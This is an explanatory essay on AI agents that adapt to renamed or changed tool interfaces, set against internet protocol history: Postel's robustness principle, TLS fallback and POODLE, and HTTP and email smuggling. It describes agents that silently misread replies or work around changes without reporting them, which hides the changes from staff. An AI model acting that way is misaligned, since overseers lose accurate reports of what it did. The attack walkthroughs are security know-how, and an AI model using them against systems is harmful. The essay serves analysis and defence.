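# AI agents that work around changed interfaces, and the errors this can hide

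## What happens when an interface changes under a strict or a tolerant client

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as web services, databases and command shells. Companies use agents to answer customers' questions in ordinary language, with data fetched from one or more services. Over time, the owners of those services rename fields, add values and retire functions. An ordinary program that meets such a change often stops with an error message, and then somebody repairs it. An agent often finds a way to carry on, which in many cases saves trouble but in others produces a wrong answer without anyone learning that the service has changed. Internet engineers have argued for decades over a similar trade-off, under the name of the robustness principle, but their programs could not guess what a word meant, as an agent can.

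### A stock service and its clients

Take a shop whose website has a chat assistant. The assistant looks up stock levels in a separate system, the stock service. The service's interface, or API (application programming interface), is the set of requests it accepts and the form of its replies. Whatever sends the requests, program or agent, is the client. A reply might be one line of JSON, a common notation for data with named fields:

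`{"item": "kettle", "status": "in_stock"}`

The reply includes an HTTP status code, a three-digit number that sums up how the request went. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, the official list, says that codes beginning with 2 mean the server received, understood and accepted the request. Codes beginning with 4 indicate a mistake in the request, and those beginning with 5 indicate a failure on the server. The code covers only how the request was handled, so a success code such as 200 can accompany a reply containing a word the client doesn't recognize.

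A schema is a machine-readable description of which fields and values an interface allows. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, defines it as a list of rules that divide all documents into those that fit the schema and those that violate it. A program called a validator applies the rules. A schema can list the permitted values for a field like `status` under the keyword `enum`, as JSON Schema's *Enumerated and constant values* explains. Suppose the shop's old schema permits `in_stock` and `sold_out`.

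The language model inside an agent cannot contact the stock service directly. It writes out a call, and the ordinary code around it, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as a loop that runs the model, handles its tool calls, and determines when to stop. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. This division matters when an interface changes, because the harness can check a reply against a schema before the model reads it, or pass along the raw text and leave the model to handle anything unexpected.

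Many harnesses reach their tools through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a service publishes a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description, an input schema and, optionally, an output schema. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) stresses that models choose between tools by reading the descriptions. If a tool has an output schema, the service must follow it, but the client only "should" check that it has. Errors that arise while a tool runs, such as a date in the wrong format, should go to the model so that it can correct itself and try again, which makes recovery by the model the normal response to such errors.

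### The first call after the rename

In *The Tool Version Bump Your Agent Quietly Adapted To*, a blog essay published on tianpan.co in June 2026, Tian Pan describes a stock service that renames `in_stock` to `available`. The example is an illustration, not a record of an incident. The release notes mark nothing as a breaking change, meaning a change after which a client written for the old version no longer works correctly. They should have, because Google's *Backwards compatibility*, a set of rules for interface designers, treats a rename as a removal plus an addition and forbids removals within a major version.

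A strict client is a program that stops with an error when a request or reply does not match the agreed form. Aberbach's *Making Java enums forwards compatible* gives the example of a pet shop app that knows three order statuses: placed, approved and delivered. When the shop adds a fourth, `in_transit`, every copy of the app that customers have not yet updated crashes because it cannot convert the new value. The crash reports include that value, so the developers can find the cause almost immediately, but customers have a broken app even though nothing was wrong with their orders.

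An agent that reads `available` may take it to mean what `in_stock` meant and give the customer the right answer. Or it may look for `in_stock`, fail to find it and tell the customer that the kettle is sold out. In Pan's story, the agent does the second. The dashboards show no problem, and six weeks pass before someone notices that "out of stock" replies have risen from two percent of queries to eleven percent.

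A capable model may seem unlikely to take `available` for its opposite, but the mistake becomes more likely if the shop wrote its instructions for the old version and told the agent to confirm stock only when it sees `in_stock`. The agent would then be following its instructions. Pan's figures also imply something the essay doesn't mention. If two percent is the true share of sold-out items, and every query concerns stock, the agent misread about nine in every 98 replies showing an item in stock, or roughly one in eleven, and read the rest correctly. The figures are invented and prove nothing, but this inconsistency is realistic. Anthropic warns that agents behave differently from run to run, so a task that passed once may fail the next time. Somebody who checked the shop's assistant with two or three questions would probably have seen only correct answers.

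Ordinary programs can be tolerant too. A careless line of code that displays "in stock" if the status equals `in_stock` and "sold out" otherwise would show every product as sold out instead of crashing on the new word. Orders would stop, and somebody would investigate the same day. The agent's error lasts longer because it is smaller and more scattered.

A tolerant client does not always have to guess. Aberbach's repair for the pet shop keeps the unknown word, labels it as unknown and shows it to the customer unchanged, as in "Your order status is: in_transit". This follows an older tradition. In *Tolerant Reader* (2011), Martin Fowler advised programmers to take only the elements they need from a reply and ignore the rest, so that an added field breaks nothing. arc42's *tolerant reader* describes a shop that reads four fields from a payment provider's messages. The provider adds three more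 fields over two years, and the shop needs no changes. When the provider then renames `status` to `state`, the shop's contract tests, which automatically check the message format a client relies on, catch the break before it reaches customers. An agent goes further than the programs in this tradition, because it interprets the data it needs as well as ignoring the data it does not.

### Form, type and meaning

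The rename is a change of form, which covers fields, values and parameters that the owner has renamed or removed. Such changes can also affect requests, as in another of Pan's examples, where a search service renames its parameter `query` to `search_query`. The agent keeps sending the old name, which the service ignores. The service falls back on its defaults and returns an empty result, and the agent reports that there were no matches. Pan writes that strict clients fail when they assemble the request, but this seems to give them too much credit. A strict client that still held the old definition would also send `query`, and the mistake would surface only if the service rejected parameters it did not recognise, so the service hides this error more than the agent does.

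A type change keeps a field's name but changes the kind of value it holds, such as from text to a number or from a flat list to a nested one. Google's rules forbid this even when the transmitted data remain compatible, because it breaks the code that tools generate from the definitions. Validators catch it easily. An agent will usually read `12` and `"12"` the same way, which does no harm. According to Pan, the danger is in readings that are almost right. If the stock service replaces a single quantity with a list of quantities, one per warehouse, the agent might report the first entry as the total, and the customer would see a plausible but wrong number.

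An interface's meaning can change while its form stays exactly the same. Pan imagines a `region` field that used to refer to the warehouse and now refers to the customer. Google gives more ordinary examples. In one, a service that used to return all results starts returning them a page at a time, and older clients treat the first page as the full set. In another, a default changes, so a book entered without a genre is now non-fiction instead of fiction. In the shop, `in_stock` might begin to include goods still at the supplier. A strict client accepts all of these changes because it compares only forms, and the forms match. An agent may even have an advantage here. If the owner has updated the tool's plain-language description to explain the new meaning, the agent reads it and could act on it, which a compiled program can't do.

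Under MCP, validation can miss even a change of form, because the output schema comes from the service. If the owner changes the word and the schema together, and the harness fetches the new schema, `available` is a permitted value and the check passes. The Java app in Aberbach's example instead compared the reply with a list that its own programmers had compiled into it. Version numbers do not solve this problem. Since July 2026 every request has carried a protocol version, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced, but that number identifies the edition of MCP in use, and the specification lists no version among the parts of a tool's definition. A service can send a notice that its list of tools has changed, but whoever wrote the harness decides what the client does with it.

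### Four outcomes

A workaround is any step an agent takes to finish a task after the expected route has failed or changed. It can succeed or fail, and the agent may or may not report it.

| Outcome | What the customer reads | What the shop's staff learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stop with an error | The assistant cannot check stock at the moment | The status word has changed |
| Correct workaround, reported | The kettle is in stock | The status word has changed, and the agent read `available` as `in_stock` |
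| Correct workaround, not reported | The kettle is in stock | Nothing |
| Wrong result, not reported | The kettle is sold out | Nothing, until someone studies the sales figures |

An agent can also guess wrong and report the guess, which does less damage because somebody can check it.

A strict client would have exposed the rename in every row, because it stops at the first unknown word whether or not a guess would have been correct. In the two middle rows, the shop would have lost answers that the agent got right. Stopping prevents a wrong answer only in the last row. If the owner had kept the word `in_stock` but changed its meaning, the strict client would not have exposed the change in any row.

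The outcome in the third row doesn't harm the customer, but the shop now depends on an interpretation that no one on its staff has seen or approved. If `available` later comes to cover goods that the supplier could deliver within a month, the agent's interpretation will be wrong, and staff will have no earlier note to help them find the cause. The third row also looks the same as the fourth in the ordinary records, because both show a status code of 200, a finished conversation and no alarm.

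The following terms separate the service's part in such a failure from the agent's. A fault is loud when it produces an explicit error message, and quiet when the call reports success but the content is wrong or incomplete. A silent failure is a wrong outcome that nobody is told about. Either kind of fault can lead to one, since an agent may receive a plain error message and still give the customer a confident answer. A fabrication is an answer that states as fact something that is wrong or that the agent's data do not support. In an abstention, the agent says that it does not know, as in "I cannot tell whether the kettle is in stock." These distinctions matter more when agents act as well as look things up. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end a conversation by saying that it has booked a flight, but the booking has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

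### The case for tolerance

Advocates of tolerant agents begin with the drawbacks of a client that stops when an interface changes. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, write that conventional connections between services require updated client libraries, compatibility tests and coordination between firms for each new version of an interface, so many useful connections are never built. Large platforms also have a reason to keep connection difficult, because customers who cannot take their data elsewhere tend to stay.

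Agents can work out which field in one system corresponds to which field in another, and write the code that converts between the two. Where a platform offers no interface at all, an agent can operate its web pages as a person would. Marro and Torr point to WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans. They expect the largest gains for those who could never afford the engineering, such as charities and local administrations, and for users who want to leave a dominant platform without losing their data and contacts. On this view, engineers should no longer have to spend time on changes as small as the shop's rename.

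*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier design, Agora, in which agents use fixed routines for frequent messages and natural language for rare ones. In a small demonstration, one agent asks another for weather forecasts. At first they use natural language, which costs an average of 0.020 US dollars per exchange. They then agree on a format that limits the weather to four words (sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy), and each writes a routine to handle its side. This setup costs 0.043 dollars once, so it pays for itself after little more than two uses. In a larger demonstration, 100 agents handled 1,000 queries for 7.67 dollars, compared with 36.23 dollars for a network that used only natural language. When a routine fails unexpectedly, the agents can return to natural language to resolve the problem, and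 Marro and colleagues say that Agora copes robustly with changed interfaces.

Agora runs its high-volume traffic through strict code, partly because models are expensive and partly because, as Marro and colleagues write, natural language leaves room for errors that routines minimise. It falls back to natural language, which is more tolerant, when a routine fails. If the weather service switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit without renaming the field, the routine would keep running and the fallback would never be triggered. The comparison between the two networks measures cost, not how often a fallback to natural language produced the right answer.

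Marro and Torr acknowledge that agents may invent correspondences between fields or leave out critical ones, which leads to "silent data corruption", and that a small change in the format of a reply can break a connection in ways that are hard to trace. They regard these as engineering and governance problems and think the benefits are still worth pursuing. They may well be right, but that depends on how often agents make such errors, which an argument from cost cannot establish. A shop that shuts down its assistant at every rename wastes money if agents read a renamed value correctly 999 times in 1,000 and flag the change. But if they misread one reply in eleven and say nothing, the shop turns away customers for six weeks. The evidence therefore has to show how often an agent gives a wrong result without reporting that an interface has changed or failed, and in how many of those cases a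 strict client would have stopped.

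## How tolerating errors reshaped internet protocols

In January 1980, Jon Postel set out how internet programs should handle messages that did not quite follow the rules. Engineers now call his approach the robustness principle, and it appears in two specifications from that month. The RFC Editor's *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (1980) covers IP, the protocol that carries packets of data between networks. In it, Postel asked for programs to be conservative in sending and liberal in receiving. The RFC Editor's *DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (1980) covers TCP, which turns those packets into a reliable stream, and contains the wording people still quote: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others".

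Postel gave IP this rule because different people would write programs from the specification and might interpret it differently, even though he had tried to make it explicit. The rule covered only packets that a program could interpret, which it should accept despite technical errors "where the meaning is still clear".

*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) quotes a 1996 version that went further. Under it, programmers were to tolerate faulty input and, when in doubt, discard it silently, returning an error message only if the specification required one. Without an error message, the sender gets no sign that its message was faulty, whether the receiver tolerates the message or discards it.

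### How an accepted error becomes permanent

*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) comes from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee concerned with the internet's overall design. It is partly a retraction. Thomson and Schinazi find three demands in the old principle: software should continue unrelated work despite its own defects and those of other software, withstand input crafted by an attacker, and cope with input the specification doesn't cover, which on some interpretations means working out what the sender probably intended. They regard robustness to defects and attacks as necessary. But they write that tolerating unexpected input is no longer best practice in all scenarios, and they call ignoring faulty or ambiguous input "almost always the incorrect solution". An agent that reads `available` as `in_stock` is doing what they warn against.

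They argue that tolerating errors creates a feedback cycle. Suppose one program sends a slightly wrong message and another accepts it. The first program's developer sees a working connection and leaves the mistake in. Other developers then have to accept the same mistake to communicate with that program, and after a few years it is effectively part of the protocol. A new program that follows the written specification exactly may fail to connect. Engineers describe programs that match each other's mistakes as "bug-for-bug compatible", and they call the spread of incompatible behaviour through accepted errors "protocol decay". This decay makes it harder for new implementers to enter, because they must discover quirks that nobody wrote down, and at internet scale only a few companies have the resources to test for them all.

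Thomson and Schinazi think that widely used protocols settle into one of two stable states. If most programs enforce the specification, a new program with a bug fails at once, and its developer has to fix it before anyone can use it. If most programs tolerate errors, the buggy program works, and the developer of the next one has a strong incentive to tolerate the same errors. A single strict client among many tolerant ones therefore fails where the others work and has little other effect.

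Their example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS connection opens with a message from the client, the ClientHello, which can carry optional fields, called extensions, in any order. Some widely deployed servers broke off the connection if the last extension was empty. Developers of browsers and other clients could not repair other people's servers, so they made sure that a non-empty extension always came last, and anyone writing a new client had to learn to do the same. The example is slightly awkward for the argument because these servers were too strict, rejecting messages they should have accepted. The clients tolerated the servers' fault by rearranging messages that were already correct.

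Thomson and Schinazi propose active maintenance as the remedy. A programmer who meets a case the specification doesn't define reports it, the standards group revises the specification, and everyone updates. If one program is at fault, contacting its developer may be most effective, since fixing one bug takes far less work in the long run than living with the workarounds. They also recommend "virtuous intolerance", which means stopping with a fatal error in unspecified conditions so that faults get attention. This works only if enough strict programs are in use for a new one to run into them early, if the specification supports the strictness, and if the error is reported to somebody who can fix it. They mention an error code in HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, that programs use to refuse connections whose encryption is too weak, and they credit it with improving security across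 the software in use.

They accept a temporary workaround where a fix will take a long time to reach users, preferably with a written description and a plan for its removal. They restrict the advice to software that somebody can update, and they record that approval within the board was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted how widely the guidance applied. They rely on the experience of people who maintain protocols and do not measure how often tolerance leads to decay. The TLS version problem, described below, is documented well enough to check their argument against.

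### When receivers reject anything new

Too little tolerance also does damage. When deployed systems reject or mishandle anything new, a protocol can become impossible to change, a problem called ossification. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170; Thomson and Pauly, 2021) attributes this largely to extension mechanisms going unused. If a field has held the same few values for years, a program that wrongly rejects all others will appear to work until somebody sends a new one, and by then thousands of copies may be in use.

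DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into addresses, stores its information in records of various types. For a long time, a new type took years of coordination before anyone could rely on it, so the designers of a scheme against forged email put their data in the general-purpose text record instead. New email headers did not need this coordination, because every mail program has to skip headers it does not know. New headers appear so often that a program that failed to skip them would show the fault almost immediately.

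The pet shop app that crashed on the status `in_transit` is a small example of ossification. A shop that knows a new status will crash its customers' apps will hesitate to add one, even if it would be useful. An agent that can interpret an unfamiliar status removes this obstacle, which counts in favour of agents. In principle, decay comes from accepting errors and ossification from rejecting valid additions, but the receiver often cannot tell an error from an addition. The word `available`, for example, could be a legitimate new status or a programmer's mistake.

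In practice, faults and workarounds also reinforce each other. When some DNS servers mishandled a mechanism for extending the protocol, the programs that query them began retrying without it. Users noticed nothing, and the faulty servers stayed in service. Thomson and Pauly recount that the industry had to agree on a "flag day" in 2019 to end the workaround. Coordinating this took enormous effort, and a small number of incompatible servers, along with the names they served, became unreachable for most users.

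### Browsers, faulty servers and POODLE

TLS succeeded SSL 3.0 and has had four versions, from 1.0 to 1.3. Before TLS 1.3, the client used its ClientHello message to name the highest version it supported, and the server replied with the highest version both supported. A server that supported only TLS 1.0 should have answered an offer of TLS 1.2 with TLS 1.0, and the connection would have continued. Many servers broke off the connection instead, a fault called version intolerance. According to the slides *TLS 1.3 and Version Intolerance*, people had documented the problem since at least 2003.

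Cloudflare's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* describes three choices that browser makers had when TLS 1.2 arrived. They could enable it and lose access to some websites, wait for owners to fix their faulty servers, or retry each failed connection with an older version. Users expect websites to keep working after a browser update, which ruled out the first option. Waiting a year had not helped. So most browsers retried failed connections with TLS 1.1, then 1.0, and finally SSL 3.0.

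Given those choices, it is hard to say they were wrong. text/plain's *TLS Fallbacks are Dead* (2016) calls the retries an ugly but practical hack that let browsers adopt stronger encryption before some popular servers were ready. The retries also slowed connections, complicated the code and created a security hole. It follows from the argument of RFC 9413 that they hid faults too, because the owner of a faulty server saw a website that loaded in every major browser and had no reason to look for a problem.

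The security hole arose because a browser could not determine why a connection had failed. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014), an advisory dated September 2014, showed how to exploit it. POODLE stands for Padding Oracle On Downgraded Legacy Encryption. The attacker must control some part of the network between browser and website, such as a wireless hotspot, and proceeds as follows.

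1. The attacker blocks every attempt to connect with TLS 1.0 or later. The browser takes the failures for the work of an old server and retries until it reaches SSL 3.0, even though both sides support something better.
2. A script on a page that the victim has open makes the browser send many requests to the target website. Each one includes the victim's cookie, a secret string that keeps the user logged in.
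3. SSL 3.0 encrypts data in blocks of fixed size and fills up the last block with padding, most of which the server does not check. The attacker replaces the padding block with a copy of an earlier block that contains part of the cookie.
4. The server usually rejects the altered message. About once in 256 attempts it accepts, and from that acceptance the attacker can calculate one byte of the cookie.

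Decrypting a 16-byte cookie would therefore take around 4,100 requests, which a script can send without the user's help. The attacker can then use the cookie to pose as the user. The encryption weakness was in SSL 3.0, which was nearly 18 years old, and most connections would never have used it if browsers had not retried failed connections with older versions of the protocol.

Möller (2014), in *This POODLE bites*, the announcement on Google's security blog, said that Chrome would begin testing the removal of the retry to SSL 3.0 that day. He warned that the change would "break some sites" and that their owners would have to update them quickly. According to text/plain, by May 2016 Firefox and Chrome had both removed their version fallbacks, and servers had become much better at handling TLS 1.1 and 1.2.

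For clients that still needed to retry, Möller and a colleague at Google wrote a standard, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015). A client that retries with an older version adds a special value to its list of encryption methods to declare that this attempt is a fallback. If the server supports a newer version than the one offered, something went wrong on the way, and the server refuses the connection with a fatal error. A server too old to recognise the value ignores it and connects. Clients can still fall back, but they have to declare it, and the server can refuse. Moeller and Langley allowed some exceptions. They thought that while a new version is being introduced, a smooth fallback to the previous one may be better than no connection, and a client could then leave the signal out. The signal is now obsolete,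 retired by the same document that banned TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

### Disguise and grease

None of this repaired the servers that rejected versions they did not know, and TLS 1.3 was coming. In August 2016, Qualys' *TLS Version Intolerance in SSL Pulse* predicted that the problem would last as long as engineers kept publishing new versions. Kario's *Thoughts on Version Intolerance* gives partial results from a scan of 12,606 servers. Only one rejected an opening message for TLS 1.2, but 469 (3.7%) rejected one for TLS 1.3, and 556 rejected one for TLS 1.4, which did not exist. Servers had come to accept the version they encountered every day, as the explanation from disuse predicts. The scan cannot show how much of the improvement came from repairs and how much from owners replacing old machines.

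Adam Langley predicted in 2016 that browsers would have to bring the old workaround back. The designers of TLS 1.3 avoided that by hiding the new version from servers that could not handle it. Under the current standard, which the IETF published in July 2026, the version field in the ClientHello always contains the number for TLS 1.2. The client lists the versions it actually supports in an extension, which older servers are supposed to ignore. Network devices that inspect traffic caused similar trouble, so clients and servers can also exchange a few dummy messages that make a TLS 1.3 connection look like a resumed TLS 1.2 connection.

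The disguise gets the new protocol through, but the old field can never again do its original job. The standard is otherwise strict, and advises against retrying with older versions. If a TLS 1.3 server agrees to use TLS 1.2, the random number in its reply must end with the letters "DOWNGRD" followed by a byte with the value 1. A client that supports TLS 1.3 must end the connection if it sees those bytes.

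*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves a group of values that will never mean anything, to stop the same thing happening to the new extension. Clients such as browsers pick some of these values at random and include them among their real offers. A correct server ignores them. A server that rejects unknown values fails the first time such a client connects, so its programmer will probably find the bug during testing rather than years later, when a new version appears and the bug is widespread.

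Automatic recovery can also undermine this method. If a client changes its meaningless values on every connection, a faulty server may fail only some of the time, and a retry will hide the failure. Benjamin therefore suggests keeping the same values for a period, such as one software release, and asks clients not to retry with the values left out. Thomson and Pauly write that the method has exposed real problems in TLS, but that it exercises only a small part of what a genuine change would, and that nobody has shown it works for protocols in general.

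### HTML, BGP and tolerance by rule

The web's own page format, HTML, supports tolerating errors, although the record so far seems to favor strictness. HTML marks up text with tags, and people who are not programmers have always written it badly. In the line `<b>in <i>stock</b> today</i>`, for example, the bold tag closes before the italic tag inside it. Each browser used to repair such errors in its own way, and browser makers had to study one another's guesses. The HTML standard now sets out the repair step by step, so every conforming browser shows "in" in bold, "stock" in bold italics and "today" in italics.

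XHTML, a stricter alternative to HTML, appeared in 2000. It was based on XML, which requires programs to stop normal processing at the first badly formed tag, so a single misplaced tag could replace a whole page with an error message. Many site owners avoided this risk by labelling their XHTML pages as ordinary HTML, so that browsers would read them leniently, and XHTML never displaced HTML.

Thomson and Schinazi accept that flexibility helps with HTML, because many of the people who write it are not experts. They also write that programs with human users are ideally placed to expose errors. XHTML complicates that claim, because the visitors who saw the errors could do nothing about them. The pet shop's customers were in the same position, except that their crash reports went to the developers.

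BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, went from strict to tolerant. A router often passes on information from one neighbour to the next without checking all of it, so an invalid value can arrive from a neighbour that did not create it. The 2006 rule required the receiving router to reset the session, which also discarded all the good routes from that neighbour. Many operators and manufacturers ignored the rule and had their routers treat only the affected route as withdrawn. In 2015, RFC 7606 made this practice the standard, with a mandatory action for each kind of error, so in this case improvisation led to a better rule.

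The HTML and BGP specifications now define which errors programs should tolerate and how to handle them. With this specified tolerance, any two programs that follow the rules will reach the same result. With improvised tolerance, each programmer decides alone, so programs agree only by luck. Where they disagree, an attacker may be able to exploit the difference, as in request smuggling attacks. Specified tolerance can still hide errors, because a browser that repairs a misplaced tag exactly as the standard prescribes does not alert the page's author to the mistake. With the fallback signal in TLS, the client still had to guess why a connection had failed, but it told the server that it was falling back.

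### How far the comparison with agents holds

The shop's agent improvises when it first reads `available`. The closest parallel with the protocols is the effect on the owner of the stock service. If a rename breaks twenty clients, the owner gets twenty complaints by the afternoon. If eighteen of those clients are agents that find a way to carry on, the owner gets only two complaints and may well conclude that the two strict clients are badly written. This is the tolerant stable state that RFC 9413 describes, and one shop cannot leave it by being strict alone.

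An agent that may choose its own alternative route is also open to an attack like POODLE. Suppose the stock service returns an error and the agent looks up the kettle on a supplier's public web page instead. Like the browser, it switches without establishing whether the service has changed, the network has briefly failed or somebody caused the error on purpose. Anyone who can cause the error can therefore influence where the shop's answers come from.

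Other parts of the history apply less well to agents. Thomson and Schinazi blame much of the harm on an assumption that nobody can change the installed software. That was nearly true of web servers in 2010, but a shop can rewrite its agent's instructions in an afternoon. It could have corrected the misreading of `available` on the day of the rename if it had known about it.

Agents also adapt differently from one run to the next. Every copy of a given browser retried in the same order, so faulty servers could depend on that order. If an agent reads a word correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, the owner of a service can't depend on its behavior, so an error may be less likely to become an unwritten standard. But such errors are harder to find. Benjamin advises holding random values steady because retries hide a fault that comes and goes. A shop can reduce the variation by specifying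 in advance how the agent should handle unexpected values. It might tell the agent, for instance, to pass on any unfamiliar status word unchanged, as the repaired pet shop app does.

The largest difference is that an agent can describe what it has done. Thomson and Pauly observe that automatic recovery from errors requires automatic reporting. Their example is a feature of HTTP that lets a website offer its content from a second address. A failure there may not affect what the user sees, so without an automated report nobody learns of it. A browser in 2013 could not tell a website's owner that it had just fallen back to SSL 3.0, but an agent could tell the shop's staff how it had read `available`. Whether it does depends on its instructions and how the model tends to behave, unless the harness compares the reply with the old list of words and sends the report itself.

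## When two components read the same message differently

Tolerance becomes a security flaw when one component checks a message and another acts on it, but the two interpret it differently. The second component then does something the first did not check. Attackers have exploited this on websites for about twenty years. AI agents face a newer form, in which a person approves a tool call under one version of a tool and a different version executes it.

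### Two ways to state a length

Requests to a large website usually pass through a proxy, a server that filters and forwards traffic, before they reach the origin server, which produces the reply. The proxy often sends many customers' requests back to back over one shared connection. In HTTP/1.1, an old version of the web's protocol that nearly every server still supports, nothing separates the requests. Every server on the path has to work out for itself where each request ends, as *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) explains.

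*HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two ways a sender can state the length of a request's body. It can use the Content-Length header to give the total number of bytes, or the Transfer-Encoding header to indicate that the body comes in chunks. Each chunk starts with its own length, and a chunk of length zero marks the end. Senders need chunks when they start transmitting before they know the total length.

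An attacker can send a request that uses both methods, a total length and chunks, with a small error in the header that announces the chunks. In the example from Topcuoglu and colleagues, the proxy ignores that header as invalid, uses the total, and forwards everything as a single request for a public page. The origin server corrects the error and reads the chunks, so it reaches the end of the request sooner. It treats the remaining bytes as a second request, for an administration page that the proxy would have blocked. Security researchers call this HTTP request smuggling.

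The leftover bytes can also harm other customers. If they form only the beginning of a request, the origin server waits for the rest, and the next data to arrive on the shared connection is another customer's request. The server joins the two, so that customer's request now begins with the attacker's text. *HTTP/1.1 must die*, a 2025 paper by James Kettle, research director of the security firm PortSwigger, says that an attacker who can do this can usually take over the whole site.

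Topcuoglu and colleagues describe the origin server as more lenient than the proxy, but the proxy was lenient too. It detected an invalid header and carried on without it instead of refusing the request. If either server had stopped with an error, the attack would have failed. They argue more broadly that each server may work flawlessly on its own, so a developer who tests only one finds nothing to repair.

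Servers can also interpret a web address differently, even when the request passes between them unchanged. A cache, which keeps copies of pages to reduce the load on the origin server, may take an address to be for an image when the origin takes it to be for a customer's account page. The cache then stores the private page and serves it to anyone who requests that address.

Email has the same weakness. Mail servers exchange messages using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which marks the end of a message with a line containing only a full stop. The standard prescribes one pair of characters for ending a line, but some servers also accepted others. Timo Longin, working with the security firm SEC Consult, discovered that a sending server can treat an unusual line ending as ordinary text while the receiving server treats it as the end of the message (APNIC, 2024). The receiving server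 then reads whatever comes next as a separate email, and the person who wrote it can put any sender's name on it.

The smuggled email came from a server authorised to send mail for the forged domain, so it passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the standard checks against forged senders. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could have posed as millions of domains. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, quotes Wietse Venema, the developer of the mail server Postfix, who attributed the attack to "a COMPOSITION of two email services". It is hard to say who is responsible for a fault that lies in a combination. Microsoft and GMX changed their servers, while Cisco called its product's behaviour a feature, according to The Hacker News (2024).

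### The argument for strict input languages

Computer scientists had explained in general terms how such disagreements arise more than a decade before Longin's discovery. A program that receives a message first parses it, breaking it into parts and working out how they fit together. The result is a parse tree. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) gave the name "parse tree differential attack" to the technique of finding messages that two programs parse differently. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) proposed replacing half of Postel's rule with "Be definite about what you accept."

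The set of valid messages can be treated as a formal language, meaning a set of strings that a grammar defines exactly. Before a receiver does anything else with a message, it must check whether the message belongs to the language. How hard that is depends on the grammar. For simple languages, a simple program can always decide. For more complex ones, the validity of one part depends on other parts that may be far away, and the checking code often has no access to them. For the most complex languages, no program can decide correctly in every case, however much its developers test it.

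Sassaman and colleagues give length fields as one of their main examples of how reading one part of a message can depend on another. If a length is wrong, the receiver misreads everything after it, perhaps including the checksum that should have revealed the damage. A receiver that tries to repair errors in such a format has even more ways to go wrong. It also can't tell whether a message is ambiguous from that message alone, because that depends on which other messages the sender might have meant. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that designers should keep message formats simple, and that programmers should generate the checking code from the grammar instead of writing scattered checks by hand.

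They present this as a strict reading of Postel, who asked receivers to accept errors only where the meaning was still clear. They also endorse some tolerance, such as the rule in a 1989 internet standard that if a specification lists four error codes, software must not break when a fifth appears, though it may log the new code. They consider this safe because an error code has a fixed length, and an unknown value does not change how the receiver reads the rest of the message. Eric Allman had argued for a middle ground in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*. They reply that a balance is possible only where the format is simple enough.

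Request smuggling supports what they say about ambiguity, but it less clearly supports their advice that designers avoid length fields altogether. Kettle recommends HTTP/2, the successor to HTTP/1.1, as the cure because it builds a length into every message, which leaves no doubt about where the message ends. HTTP/1.1 seems to be dangerous because it offers several ways to state a length, and servers are free to choose differently when these conflict.

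By this standard, the shop's assistant from the earlier sections does nothing dangerous when it accepts the unknown status `available`, because the word has its own field and every program that reads the reply finds it there. The risk begins only when the agent decides what the word means. A grammar cannot define that meaning, or the meaning of a tool's plain-language description.

### Why request smuggling persists

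Researchers described request smuggling in 2005, and Kettle revived interest in it in 2019. Since then, companies have tightened their servers and installed firewalls that block known attack patterns. Kettle argues that much of this has hidden the problem. The firewalls block the standard tests for smuggling, so a website can pass them even if its servers still read the length of the same request differently.

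One of the largest flaws in the 2025 paper was found by mistake. A researcher named Wannes Verwimp reported that he could redirect visitors to a site behind Cloudflare, a company that runs proxies for a large share of the web. The people affected had been trying to reach other websites, including banks. Kettle thought the attack could not work, because Cloudflare's cache answered the request before it reached the site. But the servers that read the request differently were inside Cloudflare's own network, and the flaw exposed more than 24 million websites. Cloudflare patched it within hours. Its competitor Akamai took 65 days to fully resolve a different flaw after Kettle contacted the company.

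Amazon's cloud division, AWS, chose not to fix a related flaw. One of its proxies fails to recognise certain malformed headers and passes them on to servers that recognise them. AWS already knew of the flaw when Kettle reported it, and said that fixing it would break compatibility with very old programs that send malformed requests. Website owners can turn on stricter handling by changing two settings. RFC 9413 predicts this outcome, in which other people's software comes to depend on errors being accepted. Here, the people who need the tolerance are largely not the people exposed to the attack.

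HTTP/2 helps only if servers use it along the whole route. Many proxies accept it from browsers and then translate requests into HTTP/1.1 for the origin server. Kettle considers this worse than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because the translation adds another way of specifying the request's length. PortSwigger sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but affected companies confirmed many of the findings by patching the flaws and paying rewards.

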